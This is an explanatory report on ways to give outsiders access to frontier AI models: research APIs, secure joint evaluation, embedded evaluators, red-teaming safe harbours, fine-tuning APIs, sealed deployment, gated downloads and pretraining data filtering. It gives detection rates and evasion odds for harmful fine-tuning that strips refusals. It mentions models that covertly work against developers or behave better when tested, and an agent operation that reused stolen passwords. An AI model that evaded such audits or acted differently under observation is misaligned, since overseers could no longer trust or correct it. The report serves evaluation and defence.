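In one demonstration, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one layer to 10. The model then produces a word like "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention takes three lines of code, and the researcher doesn't need to store the model. Researchers can use the same method to collect gradients, alter weights or train a small additional model.

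NDIF mainly reduces the cost of studying large models. A model with 530 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) needs about a terabyte of processor memory, so it has to run on many processors at once. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied small models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although much better open models existed. Publishing weights had not been enough to get researchers to study the best open models. With NDIF, many researchers share one loaded copy of a model, and each sends only a short description of the experiment.

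NDIF can host very large models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, by dividing the weights among several machines. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* reports that NDIF and a European counterpart, eDIF, give researchers free access to the internals of widely used open-weight models. It adds that no provider was known to reveal the internal states of a closed model.

### What would a closed model require?

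NDIF's designers didn't have to hide the weights of the models it hosts, since anyone could download them. The developer of a closed model would have to hide its weights, and a research API makes that difficult.

A typical layer in a neural network multiplies its input, a list of numbers *x*, by a table of weights *W* to produce an output *y* = *Wx*. A researcher who can set *x* and read *y* can recover *W* one column at a time. If the first number in *x* is 1 and the rest are 0, *y* is the first column of *W*. Moving the 1 to the second place gives the second column. The researcher could recover all the weights of a layer with 10,000 inputs in 10,000 measurements, and one request can contain many of them. But the experiment with the three neurons also depended on setting and reading values in this way.

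A ban on downloading weights is therefore not enough. Casper and colleagues also think it is stricter than necessary, because an auditor who sees a small subset of the weights poses little risk. They want a procedure in which the developer could object to a particular request and someone would rule on the dispute.

The host could also limit what leaves its computers. In the example about politics, the auditor needs to know how accurate the classifier is, but doesn't need the millions of activations used to train it. Returning only the accuracy would protect the weights well and suit researchers who know exactly what to measure, but it would frustrate those who want to explore the model without knowing what they'll find.

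Casper and colleagues describe another design in which auditors get full access to mock versions of the model and its data. They develop their tests on these, then submit the tests for the host to run on the real model. This would let auditors correct most mistakes in their code before the host runs anything.

To protect the public, the developer would also have to vet researchers or check what they generate, because someone who can fine-tune a model or change its activations may be able to turn off its refusals. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as open questions how each degree of access affects the risks of misuse and theft. Casper and colleagues likewise regard building a comprehensive, flexible and secure API as an unsolved research problem.

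### Would the results be reliable science?

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* gives three reasons why closed models are unsuitable for most research on language models. A research API would address some of these reasons more fully than others.

One problem is that a provider may change or withdraw a model that researchers are studying. A research API solves this only if the host lets researchers choose an exact version, keeps it available for long enough, and gives some assurance that it is the same model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* found no closed provider that offered all of this. Keeping old versions running costs money, which a developer may prefer to spend on new ones.

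Another problem is credit assignment, the difficulty of telling which part of a system caused a result. An answer from a commercial product may depend on hidden instructions, a web search, a filter or the method of choosing among likely words. If a new version does better at arithmetic, the developer may have improved the language model or just given it a calculator. A research API would largely solve this problem if it connected researchers directly to the model and let them add the other components one at a time.

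A research API could supply a model's probabilities and internal states, but researchers who want to know how training produced a behaviour would still need the training data, and often checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Without the data, they also can't tell whether the model saw the test questions during training. Open-weight models are often released without the data or checkpoints too.

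The argument is therefore weaker against hosting in general than against commercial hosting as it exists. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* recommends services like NDIF to researchers who can't afford to run open models. But a sceptical researcher could check a result from those services by downloading the same weights and running them on another machine, while users of a closed research API would have to trust the host.

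Closed models are already adequate for some research. One success shows that a model can do a task, and a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. Researchers who study how chatbots affect people should usually test the commercial products, because those are what people use.

### Keeping the test secret too

A research API lets researchers study a model without seeing its weights, but the host can see their experiments. This can undermine safety tests. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test cases can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Some test questions are also dangerous to share. For example, a biosecurity institute may not want to send a company a list of the problems an attacker would need to solve.

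*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation has to protect both sides, and considers hardware and cryptography as ways to do it. With hardware, the developer and the evaluator could use a trusted execution environment. Suppose the institute has 500 secret questions. It would work like this:

1. The two sides agree on a program that will put the questions to the model and mark the answers.
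2. Each side checks a cryptographic report from the processor, which shows that the machine is running that program and no other.
3. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the institute sends the encrypted questions. Only the sealed area can decrypt them.
4. The program releases the score, say 140 out of 500, and deletes everything else.

Cryptographic methods can instead calculate the score while the data stays encrypted. The two sides then don't have to trust the processor's maker, but the calculation takes far more computing power, which is a serious drawback for a large model.

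Secrecy on both sides makes the result harder to interpret. Unless the program also releases some of the model's answers, the institute can't tell whether a low score reflects missing knowledge, refusals or a misread format. But each extra output could reveal part of the weights or the questions. The institute also needs proof that it tested the model the company uses, since the company could submit a safer version. Joint evaluation therefore suits a fixed test with a simple score better than an open-ended investigation.

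### Evaluators inside the company

Casper and colleagues also proposed letting auditors work with the full model in a secure room at the developer's offices. They compared this to how International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities and how financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts and professional rules. Auditors might leak secrets, but developers already face that risk from employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

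AI companies began to try something similar in the autumn of 2026. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested models through APIs, often shortly before release. In June, for example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API. OpenAI supplied a version without the usual safeguards and showed METR the model's raw chain of thought, its reasoning text before it answers. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot earlier that year in which it examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

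Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, points out that the behaviour behind July's break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. A model may already be dangerous while only the company's staff use it. The risk also depends on company procedures that nobody can examine through an API, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

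In September the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. The table shows the main arrangements that followed.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how much AI speeds up the company's own research | Internal tools and extensive non-public data |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
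| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards | Checkpoints, and records of training, tests and monitoring |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A few models with their chains of thought, internal tests and past transcripts |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |

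Anthropic went first, and according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it gave six METR staff company equipment and a place to work. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It wants evaluators to examine what it can't publish and to publish their conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has begun discussions with Hugging Face.

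OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks there from early December.

The length of these visits matters because access to a model isn't much use without enough time to study it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats time as a separate part of access, alongside access to the model and information about it. Transluce regards its six weeks as a first step and plans a more thorough assessment in early 2027.

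### What embedded evaluators can publish

METR's work at Anthropic gives the best indication of what these terms mean in practice, because it has already produced results. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a conclusion depended on the missing evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

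Even so, METR was able to disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but added that the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), all of METR, wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review, though it removed nothing. They worked only from the company's internal report. The newer terms gave METR much more evidence and a more secure right to publish, but readers of the November assessment can't examine most of the evidence that mattered.

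Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when experts could reasonably read the same evidence differently, the field can't develop safety standards by relying on judgements that outsiders can't inspect. Financial auditors check accounts against established standards, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

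Outside evaluators at OpenAI have narrower terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. This is a significant gap because the dangers of internal use are one of the main arguments for embedding evaluators. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's answers. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI provides the computing power.

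Apollo will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The restriction on publishing what employees say protects OpenAI from misunderstandings and gossip, but it also makes it harder for employees to use Apollo to tell the public things the company would prefer to keep private.

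Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessments also give the company time to fix problems before publication. This delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding about how the company makes decisions.

Critics think the programme falls short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx says interviews matter because employees point out what evaluators have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask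 to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Such work may make models safer, but it gives the public weaker evidence than an assessment by someone whose job is to check the company's claims.

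Apollo itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that these arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Embedding also gives access to very few people. A handful of METR staff can investigate a company's most secret systems, but a university group with a new idea about how language models work would still need a research API or an open model.

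### Protection for people who test without an invitation

Most outside researchers test the same products that everyone else uses. Their work can look like misuse, because testing a safeguard means asking for things the model is supposed to refuse and trying to get past the refusal. Companies' terms of service often prohibit this.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that fear of losing an account or being sued discourages useful safety research. They proposed that AI developers promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). They considered companies' own access programmes an inadequate substitute because these admit too few kinds of people, are underfunded and depend on the company's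 goodwill.

A promise not to suspend researchers' accounts is harder to keep than a promise not to sue them. A company can read a researcher's explanation before deciding whether to sue, but an automated system may suspend the account within minutes, before anyone has asked for an explanation. Researchers could register in advance to prevent this, but that brings back the problem of deciding who counts as legitimate. An independent body could make that decision. Alternatively, the company could offer a quick appeal, which would let researchers begin without permission, though suspensions would still interrupt some of their work.

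A developer's promise also covers only the developer's own legal claims. A prosecutor could still bring charges, and another company could still sue if a test damaged its systems. The promise also doesn't give researchers access to the activations, gradients or training data. Its advantage is that the developer doesn't choose the researchers or their questions, as it does in every embedded programme and could with a research API.

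## Can users modify a model, or run it on their own machines, while the developer keeps some control?

Most organisations that want a model's weights plan to adapt the model or run it themselves, rather than study it. A bank may want a model that writes the way its own staff do, and a hospital may want one that works without sending patients' records to another company. Published weights meet both needs, but the developer then can't stop anyone from misusing them. The table compares three arrangements that give users some of the same freedom, starting with the one that leaves the developer the most control.

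| | Hosted modification | Sealed deployment | Gated download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On the provider's machines | On the customer's machines | On the recipient's machines |
| Can the user copy the weights? | No | No, as long as the seal holds | Yes |
| Who can see the user's data? | The provider, unless it agrees to limits | The customer | The recipient |
| Can the developer check how people use the model? | Yes | Only through checks inside the sealed software | No |
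| Can the developer withdraw the model? | Yes | Yes, if the machine needs regular authorisation | No |

### Fine-tuning on the provider's machines

Suppose an insurer uploads 2,000 claims with the replies that experienced staff wrote, so that a hosted model learns to write similar ones.

Commercial services typically leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter, according to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences. If a layer of the original model computes *y* = *Wx*, the adapted layer computes *y* = *Wx* + *BAx*, where *A* and *B* are much smaller tables of numbers than *W*. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, *W* contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *A* reduces the input to eight numbers and *B* expands those eight back to 4,096, *A* and *B* together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as *W*. The provider can run one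 copy of the base model for everyone and add each customer's adapter when that customer sends a request.

Fine-tuning can weaken a hosted model's safeguards, whether or not the customer intends it to. Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests beforehand, and they don't normally repeat this expensive training after each customer's job. But a provider has several chances to prevent the damage or notice it:

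- Before training, it can screen the customer's examples.
- During training, it can mix in examples of safe behaviour or reduce the influence of harmful ones, as *Antibody* (2026) proposes.
- Before the customer gets the new version, it can test how that version behaves.
- Afterwards, it can monitor requests and answers. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) distinguishes monitoring by an unmodified model from monitoring by the fine-tuned model itself, which is less trustworthy because the customer's data has changed it.

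Someone who holds the weights can skip all of these checks. A defence must also leave customers with a useful model, because they won't pay for a service that preserves the model's refusals but makes it bad at writing insurance letters.

### How well can a provider spot a harmful training job?

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested a defence that combines several of these checks. They gave an AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, the training data and access to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent investigated each fine-tuning job and then scored its risk from 0 to 10. They ran 20 separate audits on each of eight harmful jobs, all of which had passed ordinary content moderation, and five harmless ones.

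The table shows how many audits of harmful jobs ended in a correct warning when the agent was allowed to raise a false alarm in 1% of audits of harmless jobs.

| What the agent could do | Harmful jobs detected |
|---|---|
| Question both models | 1.4% |
| Run a standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% |
| Read the data, question both models and run the standard test | 35.6% |
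| Read the data, question both models and adapt the test to what it found | 47.7% |
| All of this, plus summarise the whole dataset and run code | 56.2% |

The agent did much better when it could both read the training data and question the models, because the data gave it clues about what to test. Repeating the audit also helped. With only these two abilities, the agent caught 5.6% of harmful jobs in a single audit, with no false alarms. A supervising agent that reviewed ten such audits caught 49.4%.

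These percentages are less precise than they look, because each set of tools was tested in only 100 audits of harmless jobs. A 1% false-alarm rate therefore means one false alarm. One combination of tools detected 4.2% of harmful jobs at that rate but 59.5% at a 5% rate, because a few harmless jobs received very high scores. Some of the alarms were also reasonable. For example, a model that the researchers had trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent.

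Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers could still frequently evade their detector. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs a month and 20 of them are malicious. At the best rates in the table, the detector would catch about 11 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 100 honest jobs. Staff would have to sort through about 110 warnings, and about nine malicious jobs would get through. A customer whose malicious job was caught could also try again. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of escaping notice, a customer who made three attempts would have about an 82% chance of succeeding at least once.

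The host can make those retries harder by banning the account, and it can keep monitoring the models that passed. The experiment measured only what the agent detected before anyone used the new model, so a provider that also monitors use should do better. The choice of auditing model matters too, since OpenAI's o3 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4 in the same experiment, and models stronger than Sonnet 4 may do better.

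### What the customer gives up

A customer of a fine-tuning API doesn't need to buy processors or know how to run them, but has to send the training data to the provider and can use only the training methods on offer. The customer also can't keep a usable copy of the result, because an adapter doesn't work without the base model, which only the provider has.

OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning shows how much this matters. In July 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs even from earlier customers who hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can train until early January 2027, but GPT-4.1, one of the models they could fine-tune, shuts down on 14 January, according to OpenAI's list of retirements. Fine-tuned versions shut down with their base models, so a version of GPT-4.1 trained in the first days of the year will last less than two weeks. OpenAI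 gave three months' notice of the shutdown, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running.

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1. But the software company Tessl reports that OpenAI won't add new models to its fine-tuning service while winding it down, so customers probably can't fine-tune Luna as they did GPT-4.1. They can move to a competitor, since Google and Amazon still offer fine-tuning of some Gemini and Claude models, or to an open-weight model, which nobody can retire.

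### Encrypted weights on the customer's site

A hospital that can't send its records to a provider needs to run the model where the records are kept. Ordinary encryption protects data while it is stored or sent across a network, but, as Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, this protection ends when a computer processes the data. An administrator of an ordinary server could therefore copy the developer's weights from memory while the model runs.

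A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a version that combines Intel's main processors with Nvidia's AI processors. The hardware encrypts the sealed area's memory with keys that the rest of the machine never receives, detects tampering, and also encrypts the traffic between processors. A developer could use it as follows:

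1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends them to the customer and keeps the key.
2. The customer's server opens a sealed area and loads the program that will run the model. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of this software and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. This proof of what is running is called attestation.
3. The developer's computer checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. If the customer has changed the program to save a copy of the weights, the fingerprints differ and the developer withholds the key.
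4. If everything matches, the developer sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed area. The program then decrypts the weights there.
5. Users send encrypted requests to the program, which decrypts them, runs the model and encrypts the answers.
6. The program keeps the records that the two sides agreed on. It might send the developer a count of requests for billing and store the full conversations on the customer's own disks.

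The developer can make the key expire, for example every month, and renew it only for customers who follow the rules and install updates. This works as long as the server can contact the developer. Some military and government systems are air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. Someone would have to carry each renewal to the site, or the sealed program would need a clock that the customer can't turn back. If the developer issues a permanent key instead, it can no longer withdraw the model.

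Attestation shows which program is running, but someone still has to read the program to learn what it does. Kerner reports that the AI company Cohere plans to publish the software behind Model Vault so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't record or leak data. Model Vault reverses the protection in the hospital example. Cohere provides the service, and the sealed area is supposed to stop Cohere and the cloud company from reading what customers send.

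### Which models can customers already run on site?

In 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini 2.5 Pro as the first closed frontier model that customers would be able to run on their own premises. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't offer this for their latest models at the time. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Google's system supports confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed area, on both the main and AI processors. Cirrascale sells Gemini for on-premises use in connected and air-gapped versions.

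*AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were also becoming available inside customers' own data centres, through Amazon, for organisations that can't send sensitive information elsewhere.

A supplier could install a model on a customer's premises without sealing it, by putting it in a locked machine that only the supplier's staff may open and relying on guards and contracts. The machine's location determines where the data goes, but who could read the data and the weights depends on the seal.

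### What does sealing cost?

On recent hardware, sealing can slow a model only slightly, though the slowdown used to look large. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same Nvidia B200 processors with the protection on and off. The protection slowed a well-configured system by about 1–3% and a badly configured one by 30–40%.

Most of the slowdown comes from communication, because the processors have to encrypt what they send each other. Each instruction from the main processor to an AI processor took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. A simulated step of text generation used about 181 instructions, and sending them one at a time made it 2.4 times slower. Bundling them into one package made it only 4% slower.

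Results on the older Nvidia H100 vary. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured speed losses of 4–8%, which shrank as the system handled more text at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that a small model produced about 15% less text per second and a larger one about 17% less, and that users waited 22% and 28% longer, respectively, for the first word. A service that needs 100 ordinary servers would need about 103 sealed ones if each lost 3% of its speed, 118 if each lost 15%, and 154 if each lost 35%. Attestation adds little to these losses. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system that handles this check, didn't slow text generation beyond the slowdown from the sealed hardware.

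Customers could also fine-tune a model inside the seal, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. Asad and Grunseid found that training on eight processors was 10–13% slower inside the seal. The developer would then have to run its checks on the training data and the new model there too.

### What sealing protects, and what it doesn't

If the seal works, the customer can use the weights but can't read them, and the developer can't read the customer's data. The benchmarks don't show how hard the seal is to break. Asad and Grunseid assumed that the protection works. Wang and colleagues switched off Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts a computer, for their tests.

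The customer is also better placed to attack the seal than most hackers, because it owns the server and can open it, attach instruments and take as long as it likes. One successful attack would be enough to publish the weights. Sealed deployment is therefore easier to justify for a few accountable customers, such as banks and hospitals, than for anyone who can afford a server. A customer can also train an imitation on the model's answers without breaking the seal. A host might notice the unusual number of requests, but in a sealed deployment the program itself would have to limit them.

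Encryption doesn't stop a user from asking for help with a crime, but the developer can include a classifier in the approved program to detect such requests. A customer who removed the classifier would change the program's fingerprint and wouldn't get the key. Sealed deployment can therefore preserve safeguards that someone with a downloaded model can leave out. Google's on-site product includes tools for detecting harmful content and enforcing a company's policies, according to SiliconANGLE. These tools help a company supervise its staff, but the developer can rely on them only if the company can't switch them off.

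A classifier that examines one request at a time will still miss some attacks. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Each request in such an operation may look harmless, so a monitoring system needs a record of earlier conversations to detect the pattern. Many customers don't want a provider to keep that record.

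### Monitoring when the customer keeps the records

In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all requests to its Mythos-class models, and the models' answers, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* applied this even to organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the models difficult to use under this rule. For example, some companies must control who sees legal advice or drug-safety reports, and letting another business store their data can require them to notify clients and change contracts.

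Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it says it designed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic or a cloud company still runs the model, so this is not on-premises deployment, but the customer holds the records:

1. The system stores requests and answers in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys.
2. Automated monitoring reads recent records and looks for patterns across sessions and accounts, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or signs that someone has stolen a password.
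3. When it finds something, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which doesn't contain the requests or answers themselves.
4. The customer's security team collects the report, looks up the original records and decides what to do.

Pogorelec reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read the conversations, and that Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers. On Amazon Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring and keeps the data within its own systems.

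When Anthropic announced the system in September, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without storing any data until the system was ready, which meant giving up longer-term monitoring of them. A public beta began in late November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Eligible customers can use it on Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's platforms, and Microsoft's is due to follow. The beta also matters to the verified defenders in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, because on Bedrock Anthropic restricts that programme to organisations with these safeguards.

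Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay for the storage and have to investigate the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated company's security team now has to staff that work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* doesn't give a detection rate. It also mentions a "rolling window" of traffic without giving its length, so an outsider can't tell how slowly an attacker would have to work to escape notice.

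Who receives the warning matters as much as who stores the data. If a thief has stolen an employee's password, or an AI agent has gone beyond its instructions, the customer wants to know and will probably act. But if the customer is the attacker, the warning goes to the people misusing the model. OpenAI has tested a different design, Private Safety Processing, which sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal but not the underlying conversation. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that early customers were trying it and that OpenAI planned a wider release. A provider that gets even a brief signal can question the customer or suspend the account, though it may struggle to identify a false alarm without reading the conversation.

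A developer could build the same kind of monitoring into a sealed deployment. The approved program would search the records on the customer's disks and would not run if someone deleted them. The developer would then have to decide whether the program may send any warning outside the customer's premises. Some of the customers who most want a sealed deployment would not accept such warnings.

### Downloads for approved recipients

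With a gated download, the developer checks people before it gives them the weights, and has almost no control afterwards. It may ask about an applicant's employer, research plans and security measures. The recipient then accepts a licence, which might permit only research, ban certain uses or forbid sharing. Technically, the recipient can do anything with the model that someone who downloads an open-weight model can.

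Meta's first LLaMA model leaked a week after Meta began taking requests for access, and the leak is still the standard example of what can go wrong. Anyone could then download the files without applying, and the licence bound only the people who had accepted it.

Even with careful vetting, a leak becomes more likely as more recipients get the weights. If each recipient has an independent chance *p* of leaking them, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, when *p* is one in 1,000, the chance of a leak is about 2% with 20 recipients and 63% with 1,000. Better checks that reduced *p* to one in 10,000 would still leave an almost 10% chance with 1,000 recipients. A hacker can also steal the weights from an honest recipient, so the developer has to vet an organisation's security as well as its intentions.

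A developer can discourage leaks by making each copy of the model's weights slightly different, so that it can trace a leaked copy to whoever received it. A university or company with a reputation and money to lose would take the risk of being traced seriously, but someone who applied under a false name would not. Even if the developer traces a leak, it can't get the weights back.

Gating still lets the developer know who has the model and whom to warn about a fault, and it lets a company charge businesses while giving researchers free copies. It can also delay wider access, though the delay may last only a few days, as it did with LLaMA. Gating suits models that the developer could tolerate becoming public, because a model given to enough recipients probably will become public.

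## Can weights be published without the dangerous abilities?

A developer could publish a version of its model that lacks one narrow, hazardous skill, such as detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more harmful, and keep the full version on its own machines for verified users. Most people would still get privacy, the freedom to adapt the model, and a copy that nobody can withdraw. Only those who need the missing skill would have to apply for access and accept monitoring. But the plan fails if attackers can easily restore the skill.

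### Why trained refusals are not enough

Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model already has. Those abilities come from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. A little more fine-tuning can undo the refusal training.

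Once the weights are public, the developer can't make up for this with other safeguards. As Tse and colleagues point out, the remaining risk then depends largely on whether the safety training survives further fine-tuning.

### Measuring tamper resistance

Researchers measure tamper resistance by trying to restore an ability that a model lacks. They fine-tune the model on text about the missing subject and test it at intervals. They often count the attack as successful when the model does as well as an otherwise identical one that never lost the ability. They report the effort in steps (one step is a single update to the weights after the model processes a batch of text), in tokens of training text, or in the cost of the computing.

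That price doesn't account for the suitable text an attacker must find or the skill needed to use it. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) therefore wants developers to describe the attacker before they run a test, including technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that withstands attacks by a lone beginner may fail within a day against a well-funded laboratory.

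A failed attack also proves less than a successful one. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound on the worst that someone could do with a model. If someone invents a better method next year, people could use it on weights that are already public.

### Filtering the training data

If a model never learns something, fine-tuning can't uncover it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They first removed material on sensitive biology with a filter that had two stages:

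1. Software searches each document for technical terms from a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, stay in the training data.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads the other documents and decides which to remove.

The classifier needed less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for most of the training they used only the word list and dropped every document it flagged, 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier only for some of the models, in a shorter final stage, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

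O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in a biological attack. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

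The filtered models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. When the researchers instead suppressed the knowledge after training, similar models withstood less than a tenth as much. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the suppression but had no effect on the filtered models.

This is a large improvement, but the attack still used only about 0.06% as much text as the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats that amount as enough to restore the lost performance, and estimates that the computing would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can fine-tune for 100 steps can almost certainly continue for thousands.

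They think good training text may be harder to get than computing power. Their attack used a ready-made collection of documents that, together with its test questions, had cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker who wanted dangerous material rather than a harmless substitute might need expert help to assemble it.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 questions about biology papers, then gave the filtered models each question with the relevant abstract, and the models answered well. An AI agent with a search tool could find such papers itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model would add little. That argument is convincing when the user needs one fact from one abstract, but less so when the model can read hundreds of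 papers and combine their findings.

The same limitation could help a company that hosts a model. The company could train one filtered model for everybody and connect it to a restricted library only for verified scientists.

### Later tests of filtering

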